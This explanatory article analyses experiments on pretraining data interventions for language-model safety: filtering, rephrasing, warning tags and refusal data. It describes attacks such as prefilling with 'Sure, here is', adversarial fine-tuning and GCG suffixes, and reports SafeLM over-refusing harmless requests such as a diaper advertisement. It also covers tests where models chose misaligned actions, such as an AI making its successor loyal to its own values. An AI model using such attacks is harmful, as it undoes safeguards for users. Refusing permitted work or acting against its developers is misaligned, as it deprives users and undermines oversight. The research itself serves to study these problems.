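# Finding out which pretraining data interventions make a language model safer: designed experiments and data attribution

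## The four kinds of data intervention and the problem of telling them apart

Pretraining data interventions are changes that developers make to the text a language model first learns from, in order to make the finished model safer. Developers remove harmful documents, rewrite them, mark them with warning tags, or add new text in which someone turns down a harmful request. Often they do several of these at once. The resulting model may well be safer than one trained on the original text, but comparing the two does not show which change was responsible. Engineers face the same problem when they change several settings of a manufacturing process at once, and most of the terms for dealing with it come from them.

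### How developers train a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, a developer feeds the model an enormous corpus and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that its predictions improve. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training data includes more than ten trillion tokens of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It will continue a news story from the first few lines, and it may do the same with instructions for making a bomb. Many developers treat the last part of pretraining as a separate stage called midtraining, in which they change the mix of data and reduce the size of the weight adjustments.

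Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations and then, usually, on judgments by people or other models about which answers are better. Most safety training happens at this stage, typically by including sample conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests.

Benign fine-tuning comes later still, when someone trains the finished assistant on harmless data to improve it at a particular task. The usual example in safety research is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Such training can unintentionally weaken the model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that earlier researchers saw this happen to a Llama 2 chat model after training on GSM8K, and that others found lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. So the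 choice of harmless examples matters, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also concludes from the earlier work.

### Why safety moved into the pretraining data

Most commercial systems still rely on post-training for their safety, but its effects are easy to bypass or remove. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these effects often reach only the first few tokens of a response. The model has learned to open with a refusal, so an attacker who gets past the opening may get a harmful answer. In a prefilling attack, described in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes "Sure, here is" as the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Where the weights are public, an attacker can also retrain the model. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), safety fine-tuning and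 other post-training methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

One explanation is that post-training changes what a model does without removing what it learned before. As Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining*, "alignment is not unlearning". In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) worry that values introduced after pretraining may be only a "thin overlay", and note that pretraining supplies the vast majority of a model's training data and covers a far broader range of contexts. If this explanation is right, the pretraining corpus is the natural place to build in safety. But it is a hypothesis about what survives later training, and the experimental evidence for it is mixed.

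Developers have adopted at least part of the idea. OpenAI filtered GPT-6 Astra's training text for quality and safety, and disclosed that it may generate synthetic examples for purposes that include safety. Beam's developers filtered sexual content and personal information out of its pretraining data (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They also trained a separate safety model and merged its behavior into the final model.

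### The interventions

Most of the examples below come from Maini and colleagues, who applied all the interventions to one corpus of educational web pages and related text. Their models have 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Filtering means scoring every document for harm and removing those above some threshold. Maini and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5. A page scored 1 for mild swearing, 3 for stereotypes without aggressive intent, 4 for a call to overthrow the government, and 5 for hate speech or instructions for illegal acts. Two automated classifiers scored each document, and the researchers used the higher score because they preferred losing some harmless pages to keeping harmful ones. Such classifiers make odd mistakes. One candidate the team tested gave a 4 to an article about home-made motorized sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential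 radiation exposure". Filtering can also be much narrower. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed only information related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers therefore need to know the classifier, the threshold and the kind of harm to understand what a developer means by "filtered the data".

In rephrasing, a language model rewrites a harmful document to keep the facts and explain what is wrong or dangerous about them. For example, one original page was an image-gallery entry for a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a bare caption and no comments. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism. Other templates were for a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk on stage.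 Nearly all the templates were for children of middle-school age, and every sentence had to be safe when read alone. Rephrasing therefore reduces the harmful material in the corpus and also adds a lot of explanatory text for children, and either change could affect the model.

In tagging, the developer leaves harmful text in the training data and inserts a special token that labels it as potentially unsafe. Maini and colleagues put the tag at random positions amounting to 5% of the length of a harmful passage, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag in harmful contexts, and the developer can later use those predictions to steer its output. While the model is writing an answer, a search procedure considers several possible continuations, checks how probable the tag is as the next token after each, and discards the half where it is most probable. Chen and colleagues object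 that the model still learns the harmful knowledge, and a clever prompt may extract it.

Refusal data consists of dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines. Maini and colleagues generated theirs from the worst pages, those with scores of 4 or 5. A page offering stolen card numbers could become a conversation in which one person asks how to use such a number and the other politely refuses, explains who would be hurt, and suggests a lawful way to deal with money trouble. To add variety, the researchers replaced the two speakers' labels with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. Post-training uses similar dialogues, but refusal data is mixed into ordinary web text during pretraining.

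Moral education text is closely related to the refusal dialogues. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite those dialogues as short third-person articles, like those on an educational website, about the ethical principle instead of the particular request. The two interventions therefore cover the same topics, which will make their contributions harder to separate.

These four kinds do not cover every intervention. Minder and colleagues insert first-person reflections on a document's values into the document, and Li and colleagues insert a brief verdict, safe or unsafe, after every segment of text. Both methods seem to combine tagging with adding new material.

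### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The standard measure of safety in this work is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, so a lower rate means a safer model. Researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and have another model judge the answers. The rate depends a good deal on the details of the test. Minder and colleagues, for instance, mostly count an attack as successful if any of five sampled answers complies, which gives a higher rate than sampling one answer would.

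The result also depends on when one tests the model. Maini and colleagues, and later Sam and colleagues, test each model as a base model, after post-training, and after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. Base models do not hold conversations, so the first test checks whether the model will continue a harmful text when given its opening. For many purposes the last test is the most informative, because models with very different pretraining can look equally safe right after post-training and differ only after the benign fine-tuning.

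A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, by asking questions that only sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues sort the answers into four classes: helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Both kinds of refusal count as over-refusal. In their instructions to the judging model, one example of partial refusal is an answer that warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe, then offers some ways to do it.

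One measure can improve while the other worsens. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting the responses in selected training examples made a 7-billion-parameter model refuse harmful requests much more reliably, but noticeably lowered its score on XSTest, a test for over-refusal. Measured by ASR alone, the rewriting would have looked like a plain success.

### Which change did the work?

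Suppose a developer trains model A on a raw corpus. For model B, the developer filters the same corpus, adds rephrased versions of the text the filter removed, and adds refusal data. Everything else is the same, including the post-training. Model A complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests and model B with 20. These figures are invented. The three explanations below are also invented, and each fits the result perfectly.

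| Change in ASR, in percentage points | Filtering | Rephrasing | Refusal data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one intervention helps | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| All three help | −5 | −5 | −10 | −20 |
| One does harm and the others make up for it | +5 | −10 | −15 | −20 |

The last row is plausible, since Maini and colleagues saw ASR go up when they trained a model on only the safest documents. Testing A and B on another thousand harmful requests would measure the 20-point gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much each of the three changes contributed. For that, the developer needs models with other combinations of the changes.

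The headline figure of *Safety Pretraining*, a fall in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4%, has this problem because the models being compared differ in several interventions at once. Chen and colleagues avoided it by training models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets contained the same number of examples. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference within a pair is due to the filter, but this design doesn't measure the effects of rephrasing or refusals.

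Comparing published studies rarely fills the gaps. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found this for a related method that continues pretraining on documents about how a model ought to behave. Studies of that method differ in how they generate data, mix it and train, and the details are not always available, so it is hard to pinpoint when and why the method works.

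### The vocabulary of designed experiments

NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, defines a factor as an input that the investigator manipulates to cause a change in the output. Here a factor is an intervention, and the output is ASR or over-refusal. A factor's levels are the settings it can take, such as on and off, or a strict and a loose filter threshold. A configuration is one combination of levels. Three factors with two levels each give eight configurations, and models A and B are two of them.

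The main effect of a factor is the average change in the outcome from switching it, taken over the settings of the other factors. This average can hide interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Tagging and filtering should almost certainly interact, because if the filter has already removed every harmful document, switching on tagging has no effect.

The common-sense method of changing one thing at a time also fails when interventions interact, because it doesn't reveal that a benefit depends on the combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study from another field, describes two components that help only together. Both look worthless when added alone to the plain system, because nothing changes. But removing either one from the full system eliminates the whole benefit, so each appears to deserve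 all the credit.

Two changes are confounded when they always occur together, so that no analysis can separate their effects. In the comparison of A with B, all three interventions are confounded with one another. A single factor can also contain confounded changes. If every rephrased document is also a conversation or lesson for children, rephrasing removes harmful wording and changes the style at the same time, so an experiment that switches rephrasing on and off measures only their combined effect.

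### What a developer gains from knowing

The most obvious benefit of telling the interventions apart is saving money. Maini and colleagues had a language model write more than 100 billion tokens of rephrased text. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that scored best in their preliminary test was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus. A developer would want to drop a component like these if it contributed nothing, especially if it also caused over-refusal. NIST describes the same aim in industry, where engineers run screening experiments to narrow a long list of possible factors to the two to five worth controlling closely.

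The other gain is being able to predict what happens when the data recipe, the full specification of the corpus, changes, such as when new sources are added, a classifier is replaced or post-training takes a different form. Knowing only that B was safer than A gives a developer little basis for these predictions. For example, a developer might want to loosen a filter that removes too much useful chemistry text. This is probably safe if refusal data produced nearly all of the improvement at every filter setting, but it could undo most of the improvement if refusal data helped only because the filter had first removed the worst material.

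## What a series of released checkpoints can and cannot show

*Safety Pretraining* reports that ASR fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, and it also gives results for the models in between. Maini and colleagues trained a stepwise series, in which each model adds one intervention to the model before it. They also released many of their models as checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights that anyone can download and test. The series and the checkpoints provide some evidence about which interventions lowered ASR, but less than the steady fall in ASR suggests.

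### The six models

The 1.7-billion-parameter models all use the SmolLM2 architecture, and each was trained on 600 billion tokens. The raw corpus contains educational web pages, programming questions and answers, mathematics and some synthetic text.

Web pages with a harm score of 0 stay as they are. The language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrites pages with scores of 1 to 3. The refusal dialogues and moral education articles come from pages with scores of 4 or 5. The final model also trained on tagged text and generates its answers with SafeBeam, the tag-avoiding search procedure.

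After pretraining, every model went through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses sample conversations. The tuning data included two standard sets of safety examples. All the models then looked about equally safe, so Maini and colleagues fine-tuned each one on GSM8K and then compared their ASR.

| Model | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Change from the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|
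| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rephrased pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Maini and colleagues repeat the headline figures of 38.8% and 8.4% in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. In that abstract, they describe refusals and moral education as a single step.

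In the table, adding moral education gives the smallest gain of any addition in the series, 5.1 points, although the authors write that it "brings the largest gain". The model with moral education does have the lowest ASR of the models without tags.

### What is rephrasing worth?

The model with rephrased pages has an ASR 10.2 points lower than the filtered model and 5.2 points lower than the raw-data model. The 10.2-point difference is the effect of adding rephrased text to a corpus that has already lost its harmful pages. The 5.2-point difference is smaller because it combines the effects of filtering and rephrasing, and about half of the benefit of rephrasing offsets the increase in ASR caused by filtering.

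A developer would probably want to know whether to filter at all. Answering that requires a model trained on the raw corpus plus the rephrased pages, which the series doesn't include. If that model's ASR were 28.6%, rephrasing would lower ASR by 10.2 points with or without the filter, the filter would raise it by 5 points with or without rephrasing, and the developer should drop the filter. If its ASR were 38.8%, rephrasing would do nothing on unfiltered data and would work only with the filter. The published numbers fit both hypothetical results equally well.

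Maini and colleagues say ASR rises after filtering because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns cannot learn how to respond to them. This is plausible, and it would also explain why rephrased pages help, since they bring the sensitive topics back. But the series doesn't test this explanation, because the explanatory style of the rephrased pages could also make the model safer.

There is only weak evidence for the other argument for rephrasing, that it preserves facts a filter would throw away. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the raw-data model scored 35.2%, the filtered model 34.6% and the model with rephrased pages 33.0%. The models in the series all averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% across nine standard benchmarks. At this scale, neither the filter nor the rephrasing made much difference to the scores, though the lost facts may be too rare for these tests to pick up.

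### Refusals and moral education

The order of the steps affects how much credit each one receives, which is especially clear for refusals and moral education. Before the refusal step, the corpus contained nothing based on the worst pages, those with scores of 4 and 5. The refusal dialogues therefore introduced topics such as fraud and malware at the same time as examples of declining. Moral education came next and covered the same topics again.

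If they had added moral education first, it would have introduced those topics, and its gain might well have been larger than 5.1 points. The gain from refusals would then have been smaller than 8.5 points, since the two together would still lower the ASR from 33.6% to 20.0%. Training enough models to average over both orders would remove the effect of order.

The same asymmetry affects decisions about which data to drop. Moral education was the last data set added before the tags, so the 5.1 points are a direct estimate of what a developer would lose by leaving it out of a recipe without tags. There is no such estimate for the refusal dialogues, because it would require a model trained on rephrased pages and moral education without them. It is quite possible that such a model would be nearly as safe, because the moral education articles convey the same judgments in another form.

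The series also cannot show which steps cause over-refusal, because it reports ASR for each step but not over-refusal. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM, the model family that came out of the project, refuses some harmless requests. It declined to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the ground that the style was not appropriate. It also refused to design an advertisement for diapers, on the ground that it would not help with anything about children's products. The refusal dialogues are the obvious possible cause, but the rephrased pages, which treat sensitive subjects cautiously, could have the same effect.

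Maini and colleagues tested over-refusal only for safety pretraining as a whole, using 300 harmless requests that touch on controversial topics. They concluded that safety pretraining had no apparent downside, but in their introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". Measuring over-refusal at each step would have shown whether an intervention lowered ASR by making the model refuse too much.

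### The tag step

The last step has the largest gain, 11.6 points, but it is the hardest to interpret because it changes the pretraining data, the post-training and the way the model produces its answers.

Even within the pretraining data, the tag step probably changed more than the tags. The researchers tagged only harmful text, which the earlier steps had removed or rewritten, so they presumably put some of the original harmful pages back. Sam and colleagues, who reuse the same data sets, do describe adding tagged unsafe data to pretraining. If the researchers did put pages back, the tag step also partly reversed the filter. Since the filter had raised ASR by 5 points, returning the harmful pages might have lowered it even without tags.

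In post-training, the team replaced a reported 10% of the instruction-tuning data with tagged examples so that the model would keep using the tag correctly.

SafeBeam also generates answers differently from the standard test. In the standard test, the model picks each token at random from the ten most probable ones, and the researchers average over five answers. SafeBeam follows ten candidate answers in parallel and always produces the same result for a given prompt. This kind of search would give different answers from random sampling even if it didn't use the tags. Sam and colleagues also observe that under SafeBeam an answer sometimes breaks off when the model produces the tag itself, and a broken-off answer is unlikely to count as a successful attack.

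Another experiment by Maini and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the changes after pretraining can lower the ASR. They took a model with standard pretraining, added tags only during instruction tuning, and measured an ASR of about 30% after the mathematics fine-tuning. If "standard pretraining" means the raw data, the ASR fell by about 9 points from 38.8% without any change to the pretraining corpus. The same changes might do less for a model that already starts at 20.0%, so one can't simply subtract 9 from the last step's 11.6. Still, it would be a mistake to credit that whole step to pretraining on tagged text.

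The authors use the 30% figure to argue something else, that tags must be added early to survive later training. They compare it with about 8% for a model pretrained with the tags. They don't specify the rest of that model's pretraining data, but the 8% matches the result for the full recipe. If the model is the full recipe, the 22-point gap also includes the effects of filtering, rephrasing, refusals and moral education. If it was trained on the raw corpus plus tags, the comparison is much fairer, but then tags and SafeBeam alone achieve almost exactly what the full recipe does, and the other interventions look unnecessary.

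A test could settle this. The group publishes its models on Hugging Face under the name locuslab, and its *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining* includes a model whose name indicates raw data with tags. There are base and instruction-tuned versions, and a third that seems, from its name, to have had the GSM8K fine-tuning as well. The raw-data model is also useful because a raw corpus already contains the harmful pages, so adding tags need not change anything else. Testing it with ordinary sampling, with a search that ignores the tags, and with SafeBeam would separate the effect of the tags from the effect of the search.

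### Amounts of text and numbers of runs

All the models trained on 600 billion tokens, so any data a step added replaced other data. Maini and colleagues put the rephrased text at over 100 billion tokens, and in one passage they mention a synthetic data set of 300 billion. These amounts would be between a sixth and a half of a model's training tokens. Filtering also changes the rest of the data, because after removing pages the researchers must repeat the remaining ones more often or take more from the other sources.

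It is hard to know which of these happened, because Maini and colleagues put "Stay Tuned" on their project page in place of the training code and configurations, which would give the mixture at each step. The refusal and moral education steps may also differ in size. The released data sets have 1.65 million rows of refusals and 2.81 million rows of moral education, although the moral education data was made from the refusal data.

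These shifts matter because synthetic text can change a model for reasons unrelated to safety. It is cleaner than web text, and the same Llama model wrote much of it. To test for this, a researcher could have Llama rewrite the same number of harmless pages in the same formats and train a control model on them. If the control's ASR fell by 5 points, half of the apparent benefit of rephrasing over filtering would not come from how the text treats harmful topics.

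Each step's result also appears to come from one full training run. Maini and colleagues give one ASR per step, without error bars or any mention of repeats. The documentation pages for the base and instruction-tuned models, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B* and *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, each list a single seed, 42, which also suggests one run. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

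The spread over "5 seeds" in the follow-up study's ASR plots almost certainly comes from sampling five answers from one model, not from training five models. In their appendix, Sam and colleagues describe averaging over five samples and call the SafeBeam results deterministic, but five separately trained models would not all give the same result under SafeBeam. This series therefore doesn't show whether steps of 5 or 10 points exceed run-to-run variation, the differences between models trained on the same recipe.

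### Four checkpoints that form a square

Maini and colleagues present their results as a sequence, but the models they released allow a better comparison. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) lists the names of the checkpoints it used. Four of these were trained on the filtered corpus with rephrased pages. One adds nothing else, one adds tags, one adds refusal dialogues, and one adds both.

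This is a two-by-two design, with tags on or off and refusals on or off. In the stepwise series, every model with tags also has refusals. The two-by-two design includes a model with tags and no refusals, so one can compare the effect of refusals with and without tags. If refusals lowered the attack success rate by 9 points without tags but by only 2 with them, the effects of the two interventions would largely overlap. A developer already using tags might then leave the refusals out, particularly if they cause over-refusal.

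Agnihotri and colleagues' main finding is that models combining several interventions stayed safer under deliberate tampering. They write that their set of checkpoints "enables attribution of robustness to specific safety ingredients rather than to confounding factors". This is only partly right. One reason is that each checkpoint's name contains a label that seems to give the version of its instruction tuning, and these labels differ. In the table, the v9 label for the model with tags alone comes from locuslab's release page, and the other labels come from Agnihotri and colleagues' list.

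| | Without refusal dialogues | With refusal dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Without tags | v4 | v4 |
| With tags | v4 and v9 | v9 |

In Agnihotri and colleagues' own set, the model with both interventions is the only one of the four labeled v9. If it is safer than the others, the reason could be the combination of tags and refusals or the newer instruction tuning. The names with v9, unlike those with v4, also end in a code that may refer to tagged examples in the tuning data.

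The extra checkpoint solves most of this problem. Comparing the two v4 models in the top row measures the effect of refusals without tags, and comparing the two v9 models in the bottom row measures their effect with tags, so neither comparison mixes versions. If the change from v4 to v9 shifts every model's ASR by the same number of points, it also cancels out when one compares the two effects. That assumption would fail if the newer tuning helped mainly the models already trained on refusals. The two versions of the model with tags alone show how large the change is for one recipe.

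It is harder to tell whether the refusal checkpoints in the square were trained on moral education data. Their names mention rephrasing and refusals but not moral education, and Agnihotri and colleagues leave it out of their description of the series. By contrast, the loading code on the SafeLM model pages contains "rephrase_refusal_moral_ed". (The code does not mention tags, so SafeLM-1.7B appears to be the model from the 20.0% step, not the one behind the 8.4% headline.) The most natural reading is that the refusal checkpoints were trained without moral education text, but Maini and colleagues say their full recipe includes it, and "refusal" in a name might cover both data sets.

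The square is still valid if neither or both of the two checkpoints with refusals contain moral education, though if both do, it measures the combined effect of refusals and moral education. If only the checkpoint with tags contains moral education, the square is misleading, because the added moral education would make refusals seem to help more when tags are present. The developers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the data mixture for each checkpoint.

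Testing the square as released requires only generating and judging answers, with no training. To get figures comparable with the stepwise series, a researcher would also have to fine-tune each model on GSM8K for a single pass through the data, as Sam and colleagues did. For any corner where the base model is available, giving it the same instruction tuning as the others would remove the mismatch between v4 and v9. This would take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to pretrain on 600 billion tokens again.

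## What controlled comparisons have found about removing, rewriting and adding data

In a controlled comparison, researchers train models whose data recipes differ in one intervention and keep everything else as similar as they can. This avoids most of the problems of a stepwise series, but controlled comparisons are rare because each one takes at least two training runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cost, errors and slow feedback as the difficulties of experimenting with pretraining data. The few existing results suggest which interventions are worth including in a larger experiment and how large their effects might be.

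### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has succeeded most clearly in keeping models from learning particular facts. Chen and colleagues tested their pairs of models on WMDP, multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The model trained on unfiltered data answered 33.7% correctly, and the one trained on filtered data 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

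The estimate of a one-third reduction is imprecise. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, and if these are independent standard errors, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. The researchers also chose their filter and its threshold after comparing several on these same tests, so the result probably overstates the filter's benefit slightly. They describe the model size only as "medium", which makes it hard to predict how the same filter would affect other models.

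In their comparison of classifiers for filtering, a large language model given a written definition of harm did slightly better on labeled test documents than a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. But a two-step filter that used both slightly raised the pretrained model's score on the dangerous questions, and the researchers ended up using the small classifier alone. They suspect that the labeled documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real pretraining text. Because the choice of classifier can change the result, experimenters should fix it in advance or treat different classifiers as different levels of the filtering factor.

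In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, and this removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. Their weak filter worked the same way until the last 50 billion tokens, when a classifier let many of the flagged documents back in. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice so that all models had the same number of training tokens.

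These researchers controlled more carefully for guessing. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their other abilities did not seem to suffer. If guessing tricks also account for part of the 8.7 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment, no filter could have removed that part, and their filter removed more knowledge than the score suggests.

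The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards could resist.

### Filtering combined with later safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtering together with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous text. They compared models with neither safeguard, with each one alone and with both, and found that how much each adds to the other depends on the attack.

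| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | Holds | Quickly fails | Not needed to see the benefit of filtering |
| A passage in the prompt contains the answer | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning, then a passage with the answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed facts but can still use them if they appear in a prompt. Circuit breaking stops the model from using facts supplied this way, but it leaves the facts in the weights, where fine-tuning can recover them. Models with both safeguards also resisted prompts that opened with sixteen solved examples. A researcher who tested only one kind of attack could easily have concluded that one of the two safeguards was redundant.

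An attempt to strengthen the filter with added data failed. The researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information, subtly in one version and blatantly in the other, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. They expected the false facts to make the true ones harder to learn, but training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They think the text may have taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

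### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied abusive language, and their results favor leaving some harmful text in the pretraining data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, mixed with varying amounts of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean text fixed, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

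They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt instruction to be respectful. Others were supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from the Toxigen benchmark.

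| Correction | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | +8.10 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | −3.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | −1.65 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | −11.41 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | −20.05 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | −17.19 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic, but with every kind of correction, the model that had seen them was less toxic than the one that had not. Because of this interaction, a developer who tested only base models would remove the posts, while one who tested after DPO would keep some.

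Steering also damages a model, which the researchers measured by how much worse it became at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering did more damage to the model with 4chan data, so the last row doesn't compare the models at equal damage. But under weak steering, the model with 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it suffered much less damage.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. The researchers picked 10% because it gave the lowest toxicity under steering, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The models with 4chan data also trained on more text, and forum posts differ from C4 in informal style as well as abuse. A model trained on the same number of extra tokens from a polite forum would have been a useful control. The difference after supervised fine-tuning is too small to trust with two runs per recipe.

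Li, Chen and colleagues also tested both models, with and without steering, against GCG, an attack that adds an automatically optimized string of characters to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the model with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The difference between the two steered models is only 15 answers out of 200 and could easily be due to chance.

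Their explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. With too few, the model represents toxicity along the same internal direction as unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. As evidence, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations recognized toxic text slightly better in the model trained with the most 4chan data. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but that model had more of the places where classifiers were highly accurate, which steering relies on.

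### Why filtering helps in one study and hurts in another

The studies of weapons and biology measured what a model knows, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues measured how it responds. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why the results conflict. A specific fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily reconstruct it. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't require such precise information, and a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text. Maini and colleagues' explanation for the harm done by filtering may therefore apply only to behavior.

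They checked this hypothesis against the checkpoints from *Safety Pretraining*, where filtering had raised the attack success rate. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones, which fits the hypothesis. Still, the argument relies on comparing experiments that differ in model size, corpus, post-training and test. It would be more convincing if someone filtered technical and abusive text from one corpus, separately and together, and gave every model both kinds of test.

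The stage at which a model is tested also matters. The biology models had no instruction tuning. At that stage, filtering looks good for toxicity too, since the clean base model was 8 points less toxic. An experimenter should therefore treat removing dangerous facts and removing offensive text as separate factors, and shouldn't expect a result for a base model to hold after correction.

### Rewriting compared with filtering

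*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues) compared rewriting with filtering in an artificial world of drugs and health effects. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens. Some documents stated what a drug does, including its dangerous side effects, while others started from an effect and named a drug that causes it. The researchers counted a statement as harmful only if it started from a dangerous effect and named the drug, because that would help someone who wants to hurt another person.

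One model was trained on data with harmful statements removed, and another on data where those statements were rewritten to present the effect they described as dangerous. Both models then learned to refuse harmful questions. A prefilling attack succeeded 31% of the time against the model trained without the statements and 43% of the time against the model trained on the rewritten ones. After benign fine-tuning, these rates rose to 43% and 62%, respectively.

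The filtered model was never trained on a harmful statement, but it could sometimes infer one by reversing a statement in its training data. For example, after training on a statement that a drug leads to heart failure, it could sometimes name that drug when asked how to cause heart failure. A stricter filter, which removed every mention of a dangerous effect, brought both rates close to zero but also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

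Rewriting did worse than filtering here, while in the *Safety Pretraining* series, adding rewritten pages to filtered data lowered the attack success rate. These results are compatible because the experiments rewrote text differently and measured different things. In the artificial world, an attack succeeds only if the model names the right drug, and the rewritten text still contains that information. Maini and colleagues used real web text and measured whether the model complied with a request, and their rewritten pages were long explanations of why something is wrong. Rewriting may well teach a model to behave better while leaving it with more dangerous knowledge than filtering would.

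### Adding text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on large amounts of text about AI systems behaving badly makes a model behave worse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human beings, and replaced it with repeated text from the rest of the corpus. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations deceiving people, seeking power or otherwise acting against their developers' intentions, while the other's showed AI systems facing similar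 choices and acting well.

Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each question based on articles, but none for the questions based on textbooks.

| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
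|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect. The article questions alone would be weak evidence, because the model had been trained on about 2,800 documents on the subject of each question. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is more persuasive, though one language model generated both sets of questions in the same format.

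The effect of the misaligned documents is much less certain. Each question has two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time. The rise from 45% to 51% brought the model to about that level, and there was no rise on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues trained each recipe only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors. Their error bars cover eight ways of formatting the prompt, not differences between runs. Variation between runs could explain the 6-point rise, though it is very unlikely to explain the 36-point drop.

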